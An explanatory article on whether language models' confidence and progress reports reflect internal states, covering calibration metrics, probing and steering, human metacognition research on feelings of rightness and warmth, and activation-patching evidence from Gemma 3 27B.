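# Introspective reports of confidence and progress in language models

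## Models, self-reports and how a report is scored

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily make statements about themselves. A confidence report states how likely a result is to be correct, as when a model names the capital of Australia and then, when asked, gives the probability that its answer is right. A progress report states how far the current work has got, or whether it is getting closer to the goal. For example, a model may write during a long programming task that it is nearly done. Experimenters can collect both kinds of report on a single attempt, as *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) does with models that act in a simulated physical environment. People rely on such statements, which do carry some information. It is less clear that they report anything in the way that a person's mention of a headache does. That depends on what happens inside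 the model when it writes them.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within a layer, an attention step carries information between positions in the text, so that the list at the word "it" can take in something from a noun ten words back. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add to the list and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the list at layer ℓ as a running total:

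h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

Here h(0) is the list the token started with. These running totals are the model's hidden states. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. A page of prose takes hundreds of runs.

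When a model writes "I am 80% sure", it generates the "80" the same way it generates every other token, having learned from text in which people constantly say how sure they are. It can use the text so far, which anyone can read. Through attention, it can also use the hidden states at earlier positions, which the reader never sees. Much of the argument over self-reports is about how much these hidden states contribute beyond the text.

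Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and later tokens depend partly on that text. An agent also takes actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools it selects, returns the results to it, and repeats this until the task is over. The full record of steps, tool calls and observations is a trajectory. Before or during the task, the agent can also give a success forecast, which is a probability that the whole task will succeed.

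### Probes and steering

Researchers mostly use two tools to check a report against a model's internal states. The first is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, researchers record the hidden states while the model answers a few thousand questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the hidden-state values that predicts the label. If the probe also predicts correctly on new questions, the hidden states contain information about correctness.

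Barez and colleagues point out that the information a probe detects can be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property, such as how common the words are. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels shows little about the model.

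Steering tests whether a direction in a model's hidden states causally affects a behaviour. The experimenter averages the hidden states over examples of the behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden states while the model runs. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction influences the behaviour, though it may not be the whole mechanism.

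Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for confidence in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They compared 25 questions on which the model gave its answer a much higher probability than passing with 25 on which the margin was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect whether its answers were right. Adding the difference made the model pass on fewer new questions, and subtracting it made it pass on more.

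### Ways of obtaining a report

The simplest way to get a report of confidence is to ask for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to reply with only the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct, and excludes any reply without a usable number from the analysis.

Other studies ask models to report their confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven options from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1. Kumaran and colleagues used ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. The experimenter chooses how to convert the words to numbers, and the calibration of the reports depends on that choice.

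It is also possible to read a probability that the model never writes down. The experimenter shows it a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and looks at the probabilities of the two words before the software picks one:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has probability 0.63 and "False" 0.07, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.63 / 0.70, or 0.9. Some experiments use "yes" and "no" instead. The method is usually called P(True).

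Finally, a model's choices can reveal its confidence without a verbal report. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses games because a verbal self-assessment may just repeat what the training text makes likely, whereas an arbitrary move in an unfamiliar game has less precedent to copy. Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for passing. Whether a model passes depends on how much confidence it requires before it answers, as well as on how confident it is. The prompt for the second round included the warning "It's better to be safe than sorry", so a model could pass often because of the warning rather than because it was unsure. Kumaran and colleagues therefore estimated the confidence threshold separately.

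Researchers also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, using the probability the model assigns to its answer or how often repeated samples agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares both with stated percentages and worded hedges. Both are measurements rather than self-reports, since the model makes no statement about itself, but researchers often use them to evaluate self-reports.

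### Scoring a report

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are right. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A rates every answer at 80%. Model B rates its six right answers at 90% and its four wrong ones at 30%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all ten | 90% on the six right, 30% on the four wrong |
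| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.042 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, so its error is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Model B's fall in two, so its error is 0.6 × (1.00 − 0.90) + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0) = 0.18. The errors are nearly the same, yet only B's reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always states its average success rate, here 60%. Its calibration error is zero, but its reports don't indicate which answers to trust.

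The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For A that is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28, and for B it is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.042. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, plus a term fixed by the success rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. This gives 0.04 + 0.24 − 0 = 0.28 for A and 0.042 + 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.042 for B.

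AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only separation, or discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. There are 24 such pairs here. B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 and scores 1, while A ties on all 24 and scores 0.5, which is chance level. Psychologists measure the same ability in people and call it metacognitive sensitivity, a term that *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies to models.

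Each of these measures can be misleading. AUROC does not measure the level of confidence. If B's reported confidences were 9% and 3% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would still be 1. Calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. With all of B's answers in a single bin, its average confidence is 66% and its success rate is 60%, so the error falls from 0.18 to 0.06 even though B's reports are unchanged.

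A model's accuracy can also change these scores when its way of reporting stays the same. If A still said 80% but got eight answers right, its calibration error would drop to zero and its Brier score to 0.16. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in practice, with a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in calibration error across 40 comparisons between pairs of models. A claim that newer or larger models "know better what they know" therefore means little without a comparison at matched accuracy.

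The method of asking also matters, so it is hard to speak of "the model's confidence" without saying how it was measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rate every option of multiple-choice exam questions. The calibration error was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with a stated percentage and 0.45 with the verbal scale. The gap between methods can also depend on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered exam questions in African languages with an error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal.

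An agent's confidence reports can score well on single steps and still give a poor forecast for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed only if the same coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidence in each step is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

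### Four questions about a report

None of these scores shows how the model produced a report. Model B may have an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, or it may output 90% whenever a question concerns somebody famous and 30% when it concerns somebody obscure. There are four separate questions to ask about a report. Is it accurate? Did the state it describes cause it? Does it use privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that an outsider with the same text lacks? Does it rest on second-order monitoring, meaning a computation that represents and evaluates the computation doing the task?

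A confidence report can be accurate in two senses. A report of "80%" is accurate about the answers if 80% of the answers given that rating are right, and accurate about the model if the model has an internal estimate of 80%. Calibration and AUROC measure only how well reports match whether the answers are right. A model that accurately reported an inflated internal estimate would therefore score badly on calibration.

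An accurate report can also have the wrong cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, not because it examined its own architecture. Many reports are also inaccurate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini listed reading the poem aloud several times as one of the steps, which they attribute to imitating how human writers talk. To establish that an internal state causes a report, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey does this by injecting known concepts into the model's hidden states.

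Privileged access is a stricter requirement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without watching your own behaviour, while others have to go by your face or your words. Comșa and Shanahan describe a case that falls just short of this. Gemini, running at a low sampling temperature, correctly judged the setting to be low because its replies had been consistent and unadventurous. (At a high setting, the same prompt produced a muddled and wrong reply.) Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model given the same prompt and text can infer the temperature just as well. Lindsey rules out any report whose cause runs through the model's own output. *Identifying Introspection From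 the Inside* (2026) reserves the term for self-reports that match behaviour and have the right cause. Researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a report and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

Even if a model has privileged access to its internal states, it may not be monitoring them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) observe that everything a model does uses hidden states. A model reads out a hidden state when it classifies a film review as positive, for example, but nobody calls that introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule's reports could be reliable, have the right kind of cause, and depend on something no outsider can see, but it would work like a smoke alarm, without representing anything about the model's processing. They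 say better evidence would be a signal that responds to many kinds of disturbance, that other processes use (for hedging, say), and that an experimenter can separate from the cue that normally triggers it, though they acknowledge that they have no direct test.

For many purposes, only a report's accuracy matters. Lindsey grants that a model is doing something useful when it works out from its own odd replies that somebody has tricked it, though he does not count this as introspection. Someone with time to check four of Model B's ten answers should check the four marked 30%, wherever the numbers came from. The source matters when the questions change. A rule about famous names would fail on trick questions about famous people, while a working internal estimate of the answer might not.

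## Feelings about a finished answer and feelings about work in progress

People also report confidence and progress, and psychologists have compared such reports with performance since the 1960s. A student who hands in an exam paper sure that question 3 is right makes an outcome-directed judgement, which is about a result. A student who feels, halfway through question 4, that the solution is close makes a process-directed judgement, which is about work still under way. A judgement can be outcome-directed before the result exists, as when a student says "I'll get this one" before picking up the pen.

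### When each feeling occurs and what it is about

Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Following earlier work on memory, *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) describes thinking at two levels. At the object level, a person perceives, remembers and reasons. Meta-level processes assess how that work is going, and the person continues, changes strategy or stops depending on the assessment.

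Their main example is an engineer who designs a bridge. She has done similar jobs, so she judges at the start that she can do this one. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. She is surer of the second, but not sure enough to stop. Then she realises that it will go over budget, which gives her a strong feeling of error. She calls a colleague, finds other materials, and becomes confident enough to move on. If she had given up instead, she would have had to judge whether anyone else could solve the problem.

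The table lists these judgements in roughly chronological order. It also includes the feeling of knowing, from research on memory, and the feeling of warmth, from research on puzzles.

| Judgement | When it occurs | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing | Before an answer comes to mind | Whether one knows the answer |
| Initial judgement of solvability | After a brief look at the problem | Whether oneself, or anyone, can solve it |
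| Feeling of rightness | When the first answer comes to mind | Whether that answer is right |
| Feeling of warmth | During the work | How close the solution is |
| Intermediate confidence | During the work, for each candidate answer | Whether that candidate is right |
| Feeling of error | After a mistake | Whether something went wrong |
| Final confidence | On giving the answer | Whether the answer is right |
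| Final judgement of solvability | After giving up | Whether the problem has a solution after all |

Most of the feelings in the table are about outcomes, including several that occur during the work. Intermediate confidence, for instance, is a judgement about a candidate answer, made before the person has finished. Only warmth, of all of them, is plainly about the process.

The feeling of error is harder to classify. Experimenters usually measure it after participants have answered, which suggests that it is a judgement about the result. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following Goupil and Proust, lists it with confusion and incomprehension as a feeling about the process, and counts the feeling of being wrong as one about the result. In practice, the feelings "I slipped somewhere" and "this answer is wrong" tend to occur together.

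A feeling can also be about the process without being about progress. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea argues that single steps of reasoning come with a feeling of reliability or unreliability. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which someone understands every line of a proof but at one point cannot see why the next line follows. A person can also feel that every step is sound without knowing whether the steps are bringing them closer to an answer.

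### Rightness, rethinking and confidence

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, which most of them could have worked out. Thompson and her colleagues wanted to know why people stop at the first answer. In their two-response procedure, participants give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider. Experimenters often impose a deadline or a distracting second task on the first answer to make sure it is the first one that came to mind.

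Participants spend little time rethinking a first answer that feels right, and they seldom change it. The less right it feels, the longer they think and the more often they change it. Ackerman and Thompson call it surprising that people often keep their first answer even after reconsidering it, and that those who end up right were therefore often right from the start.

Much of the feeling that an answer is right seems to come from how quickly it arrives. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), Thompson and colleagues found that the speed of people's first answer predicted how right it felt, which in turn predicted how long they kept thinking and whether they changed their minds. That result is correlational, but Ackerman and Thompson cite an experiment that tests causation. Participants judged proposed solutions to anagrams, equations and word puzzles. They accepted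 a solution more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct.

Speed is usually a fair guide, since people solve easy problems faster, but it can mislead, as can other signs of ease. People judge the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but pronounceable anagrams are actually harder to solve. The feeling of rightness also partly reflects difficulty. People are less sure of their first answers to problems like the bat and ball than to similar problems with no tempting wrong answer, but in most cases their doubt is too weak to make them think again.

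To study intermediate confidence, experimenters ask for a rating every few seconds until the participant settles on an answer. The ratings tend to rise. According to Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model, people also require less confidence to settle on an answer as time passes. Final confidence can be as low as 20%, even when participants could have said "I don't know".

Studies often find that people are less confident in answers that took them longer. The usual explanation is that people take slowness as a sign of difficulty. Ackerman (2019), in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, points out that the same correlation would appear if people lowered their standard as time passed, because they would give their later answers with less confidence. She thinks both effects are present and hard to separate.

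In experiments, people reported a stronger feeling of error after wrong answers than after right ones, both on problems like the bat-and-ball problem and on a task in which they judged whether the middle of three numbers was the average of the other two. They had no chance to correct their answers, so the experiments do not show whether the feeling would have made them try again.

Confidence has a clearer effect on behaviour. *The Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 2000) describes an experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith in which students first had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence, and later could choose which answers to volunteer, with payoffs that rewarded accuracy. The rank correlation between confidence and volunteering (gamma, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.97 when students had to recall the answer and 0.93 when they chose from a list. The students almost always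 acted on their confidence, which helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate.

### Warmth before right and wrong answers

Herbert Simon and his colleagues, who wrote early problem-solving programs, suggested that people solve many problems by comparing the present state with the goal and making moves that bring them "warmer". Anyone who works like that should feel steadily warmer until the end. Some puzzles seem to go differently. Suppose water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours and cover the whole lake after 60 days. On which day do they cover half? The answer is day 59, because half the lake is one doubling short of all of it, and you either see this or you don't. Psychologists call puzzles like this insight problems.

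In 1986, Janet Metcalfe tested feelings of warmth, the sense of being close to a solution. Participants worked on insight problems and anagrams and rated their warmth every 10 seconds on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the items they solved, the ratings rose by no more than one point before the solution came. Ratings climbed more gradually before wrong answers. Metcalfe called the paper *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* because a growing sense of being close predicted a wrong answer on these problems.

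That study had no ordinary problems for comparison, so the two experiments in Metcalfe and Wiebe's *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (1987) are useful because they included both kinds. In the first, 26 paid volunteers worked on five insight problems and five that need several steps, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. Every 15 seconds, at a click from the experimenter, participants marked a 3-centimetre line that ran from "cold" to "hot". In the second, 73 students had up to four minutes per problem for insight problems and textbook algebra, such as factoring 16y² − 40yz + 25z². Metcalfe and Wiebe dropped people who had solved too few problems or had solved them too quickly to leave ratings. This left usable warmth data from 19 participants in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

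For the problems each person solved, they compared how far warmth rose between the first rating and the last one before the answer. It rose more on the ordinary problems than on the insight problems, with an average gamma of 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second. A gamma of 0.32 means that, leaving ties aside, the algebra problem had the larger rise in about 66% of the pairs of one algebra and one insight problem. A measure that accounted for solving time gave slightly higher figures, 0.26 and 0.35.

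The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that warmth is accurate, because Metcalfe and Wiebe had no independent measure of how close anyone was to the solution at each click. If a person's warmth stays flat on the lily puzzle, they may have made no progress yet, or they may have made progress they cannot feel. Rising warmth on algebra could come from comparing the work with the goal, or from knowing that such a problem takes about a minute and that most of the minute has gone.

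Metcalfe and Wiebe also had no firm criterion for what counts as an insight problem. They chose puzzles that earlier authors had classed as insight problems, and proposed using warmth ratings to define the class in future. That would be a reasonable way to sort problems, but experiments that used it could no longer test whether insight problems produce flat warmth ratings. They think the climb in warmth before wrong answers may have come from the way people decide to settle on an answer.

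### From direct access to cues

Hart, who ran the earliest experiments on the feeling of knowing in 1965, proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat calls this the direct-access account. It fits the experience of having a name on the tip of your tongue, where you seem to sense the word itself. It also explains why the feeling predicts moderately well whether a person will later recall the answer or recognise it in a list.

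The direct-access account is problematic because it requires the monitor to have information that memory can't retrieve. People with a word on the tip of the tongue can often give a first letter or length, but these sometimes belong to a different word. On this account, the feeling would still be about the right word while memory was retrieving parts of the wrong one.

Koriat proposed instead that the feeling of knowing an answer depends on how much comes to mind during the search and how easily it comes. Wrong clues count as much as right ones, because the person can't tell them apart. Somebody asked for the capital of Australia may easily think of a harbour, an opera house and an initial S, and feel that they know the answer, though these clues belong to Sydney. The feeling is still usually right, because most of what people retrieve from memory is correct. It should fail on questions that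 bring up mostly wrong clues, and in a 1995 study Koriat found that on such questions, the more strongly people felt that they knew an answer, the less likely they were to know it.

A second cue is the familiarity of the question. Ackerman reports that in Reder and Ritter's 1992 study of arithmetic exercises such as 12 × 14, people's feeling of knowing about the components of an exercise guided whether they tried to retrieve a known solution. Someone who had just seen 12 and 14 in another exercise could therefore feel that they knew the product without ever having learned it. In other experiments that Koriat describes, showing people some of a question's words in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing but did not improve their recall, which is hard to explain if the feeling comes from detecting the answer in memory. Koriat and Levy-Sadot later found evidence that familiarity affects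 the feeling first and that retrieved clues contribute a little later, if the question seems familiar enough.

If people had direct access to what they know, they should also be better than anyone else at predicting their own performance. Metcalfe and Wiebe tested this in their second experiment. Before starting, each participant ranked five unsolved problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and gave a probability for each. The researchers then compared each person's ranking with one based on how many people in the group had solved each problem.

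| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of solving | 73% | 59% |
| Share solved | 55% | 34% |
| Gamma between own ranking and result | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gamma between group success rate and result | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The gammas of 0.40 and 0.08 for the participants' own rankings correspond to AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.54. On insight problems, people's rankings were close to guessing, while the group's results predicted performance well. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) had tested privileged access in the same way with general-knowledge questions, and there too the group's results were better predictors than people's own feelings. Metcalfe and Wiebe conclude that the idea of privileged access was "overwhelmingly wrong" in their experiment.

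That may be a little strong. The group rate draws on the actual results of 48 people, which an ordinary bystander wouldn't have either. A poorer predictor can also contain information that the better one lacks. Metcalfe and Wiebe tested each predictor only on its own, so their comparison doesn't show whether people's own rankings improve the prediction once the group rate is known.

According to Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, psychologists had largely abandoned direct access by the end of the 1990s. On the cue-based account that replaced it, people may well have private information about how their thinking went, but not about whether the result is right, which they must infer from cues. Koriat separates judgements based on information from judgements based on experience. "I took a course on this, so I ought to know it" is based on information, and anybody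 with the same facts could draw the same inference. A judgement based on experience might rest on how easily a name starts to come back, a fact about one's own processing that others can only guess at from signs such as hesitation.

Something similar may apply to confidence in a finished answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes evidence that this confidence tracks self-consistency, meaning how reliably a person would give the same answer again. When people choose between two answers, their speed and confidence predict which one the majority will choose, even when the majority is wrong.

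Researchers also disagree about the mechanism behind confidence. In feed-forward models, confidence comes from the same build-up of evidence that produces the decision. Hierarchical models add a second process that evaluates the first. Fernández Velasco and Loev note that some experimental manipulations change people's confidence without changing their accuracy, and that hierarchical models explain this more easily. Feed-forward models have the advantage of needing only one process.

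### Feelings about the speed of progress

Cues such as ease and familiarity explain how people judge an answer, but not what it is to feel that work is going well. In *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (1990), Carver and Scheier proposed that this feeling depends on the speed of progress. In their account, a person pursuing a goal runs two feedback loops. One compares the present state with the goal and acts to close the gap. The other measures how fast the gap is closing and compares that with a reference rate. Progress faster than the reference rate feels good and slower progress feels bad, whatever the size of the gap. This would explain why a writer who has finished nine of ten chapters but hasn't written a new page in a month can feel worse than one who has just written the first chapter in a week.

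Fernández Velasco and Loev reach a similar view from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. A feeling about one's own thinking is pleasant, they propose, if one expects the error to fall and unpleasant if one expects it to grow. What counts is the expected rate of change:

pleasantness ≈ expected fall in prediction error per unit of time

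Most people find the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped" confusing because their attempts to make sense of it suddenly stop working. The hint "parachute" resolves the confusion at once, and the drop in error comes with a small burst of pleasure.

The theory also predicts how a feeling should change over time. A person asked for the capital of Nepal may have a pleasant sense that the answer is about to come. If the search drags on, evidence builds up that it will fail, so the expected rate falls and the feeling fades, perhaps into the irritation of having the word on the tip of the tongue. If the person remembers Kathmandu, the feeling of knowing also fades, because there is no more error to remove, but confidence in the answer is then at its highest. A feeling about speed and a feeling about the result can therefore move in opposite directions, even though both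 are pleasant.

Carver and Scheier's second loop measures progress that has already happened, while Fernández Velasco and Loev's rate is a forecast. Fernández Velasco and Loev chose a forecast because, in predictive processing, conscious experience consists of predictions. A solver who has been stuck but can now see how to solve the problem would be a test case for the two theories, though this situation would be hard to create in an experiment.

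Evidence for the newer theory is mostly indirect. Fernández Velasco and Loev admit that its central quantities are hidden and difficult to measure. One experiment they cite had people solve anagrams while rating general beliefs, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. Participants rated the beliefs as truer when an anagram gave them an "aha" moment. This shows that the feeling can affect unrelated judgments, but not that it tracked how fast error fell.

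### Three meanings of "on track"

Someone who says a task is on track may mean that much of the work is done, that the last step brought the goal closer, or that the task will probably end well. The same words from a language model partway through a task could mean any of these.

Progress toward finishing a task and the chance of success often go together, but not always. A student who makes a sign error in the first line of a five-line calculation and then works carefully is 80% done after line four, but the answer will be wrong. A train running slower than its timetable keeps getting closer to the station while its passengers' chance of catching a connection shrinks.

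It can even be hard to tell whether a step helped. One of Metcalfe and Wiebe's multi-step problems was to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs and three pegs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. The first move puts the smallest disc on the target peg, and the third takes it off. The third move looks like a step back to someone who compares the pegs with the goal, but it leaves only four moves.

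The three meanings also behave differently over time. Suppose a task has T steps of equal size. After step t:

- share done = t / T
- gain from the last step = distance to the goal before it − distance after it
- success forecast c_t = P(success, given the history up to step t)

The share done rises at every step. The gain is positive whenever a step helps, and its size may vary. The success forecast is different, because if it makes full use of the history, nobody can expect it to rise or fall. To see why, consider everything that might happen at the next step. Each possible observation o would lead to a new forecast, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each observation is, comes to:

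E[c_(t+1), given the history] = sum over o of P(o, given the history) × P(success, given the history and o) = P(success, given the history) = c_t

The middle step uses the law of total probability. In everyday terms, if you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you more optimistic, you already have a reason to be more optimistic today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the current value.

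A five-step problem might have a success forecast of 0.5 at the start. After step three, the forecast might be 0.8 for the half of the runs that have gone well and 0.2 for the other half.

| | Start | After step 3, went well | After step 3, went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share done | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Success forecast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Runs that will succeed | 50 | 40 | 10 |

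Every run is 60% done, so the forecast separates the good runs from the bad well but the share done cannot. Even so, the average forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as at the start.

A weaker version holds for any forecasts that are calibrated at each step, even if they ignore some of the history. Calibrated forecasts average out to the success rate, so their average over the same set of runs must be the same at every step. If the average climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, an experimenter knows that the forecasts are miscalibrated at some step, even before learning how any run ended.

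Checking forecasts for drift requires averaging over the same runs at each step, including any that the solver later abandons. Among the 50 runs in the example that end in success, 40 had a forecast of 0.8 after step three and 10 had 0.2, an average of 0.68. For the failures the average was 0.32. Looking only at successes therefore makes a good forecast appear to drift upwards. Metcalfe and Wiebe's comparison used only problems that people had solved, so the rising warmth they found on algebra could have come from a sense of nearness or from a sensible forecast of success. Metcalfe's data on wrong answers are more informative. Warmth rose before those too, which fits a sense of getting near to an answer, right or wrong, better than it fits a good forecast. This evidence isn't decisive, since finding any candidate answer is some reason for optimism.

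Intermediate confidence can rise without any such selection, because the answer it refers to can change. Suppose a detective has three equally likely suspects and knows that a clue will clear one of the two innocent ones. The detective's confidence in the leading suspect is 1/3 before the clue and 1/2 after it, but their confidence that they will eventually name the right person is 1/2 throughout. Anyone who collects ratings during a task has to make clear which kind of confidence they are asking for, since a steady rise is normal for confidence in the current answer but a sign of miscalibration in a forecast of final success.

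A lack of drift alone is weak evidence of good forecasting. A forecaster who answers 0.9 at every step of every task never drifts, but is badly miscalibrated if half of the tasks fail.

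## The view that reports draw on an internal evaluation

On the most favourable view, a model's self-reports express an assessment the model has already made. A model that answers "Canberra" would also estimate whether that answer is right, and would report that estimate when asked how sure it is. Others hold that the model infers a plausible figure from information available to any reader, or that it has nothing to introspect at all.

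A model can produce the same confidence rating by guessing well or by reading out an internal evaluation, so telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B at chosen points in the text and recorded the effect on its confidence ratings.

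### When the model computes its confidence

The Google DeepMind team had Gemma answer several thousand trivia questions, and it got 77% right. In a second run, they showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes without reasoning first. The prompt had a line break after the answer, then more than a hundred tokens of instructions about the classes, and then the word "Confidence" and a colon, where the model wrote its rating.

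Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes confidence only at the final colon, by evaluating the earlier question and answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it computes confidence as the answer ends, stores it in the hidden states there, and retrieves it to write a rating.

The line break between the answer and the instructions to rate confidence is a good place to test whether a model estimates its confidence before being asked. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state there can reflect the question and the answer but not the instructions. If that state contains an estimate of confidence, the model formed it before it reached the instructions.

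Two details of the design weaken this a little. The prompt begins by mentioning "an answer you previously provided", which may hint at a coming question about that answer. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the hidden state at the line break is the same as when the model first wrote the answer. That would follow if the preceding text were identical, but in the first run the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt. The experiments therefore show only that an estimate forms as the model reads its answer back. It may well form during the writing too, but that is an inference.

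### Changing the hidden states

In the first experiment, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma with a direction for confidence, built from 50 correct answers, 25 that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. If the model computed nothing about confidence until the final colon, steering at the line break should have had no effect. Steering at the last token of the answer also changed the ratings, but that token is part of the answer, so the steering could have affected either a stored estimate or the content that the model was judging.

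The second experiment tested whether the hidden state at the line break is enough to produce a rating. The researchers took 200 answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the numbers for each answer token with averages from 100 other questions. The model could no longer tell what the answer was, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer, which is called patching, and calculated how much of the rating came back:

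recovery = (rating after patching − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating)

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). If the corruption had lowered the model's rating of an answer from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24.

Noising tests whether the model needs the hidden state at the line break to produce its rating. The researchers replaced that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, leaving the answer intact. This changed some ratings, but not all.

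These results could still mean that the hidden state at the line break summarizes the answer rather than evaluates it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions of similar length. When the line-break state from a low-confidence question replaced the one from a high-confidence question, the confidence rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised low ratings. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the line-break state must carry information about confidence that applies beyond its original question.

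| Method | At the line break | At the final colon | At the token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts ratings, most at layers 21–25 | Shifts ratings, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Restores part of the rating, most at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Noising | Disrupts some ratings, most at layer 25 | Disrupts some ratings, after layer 30 | No effect |
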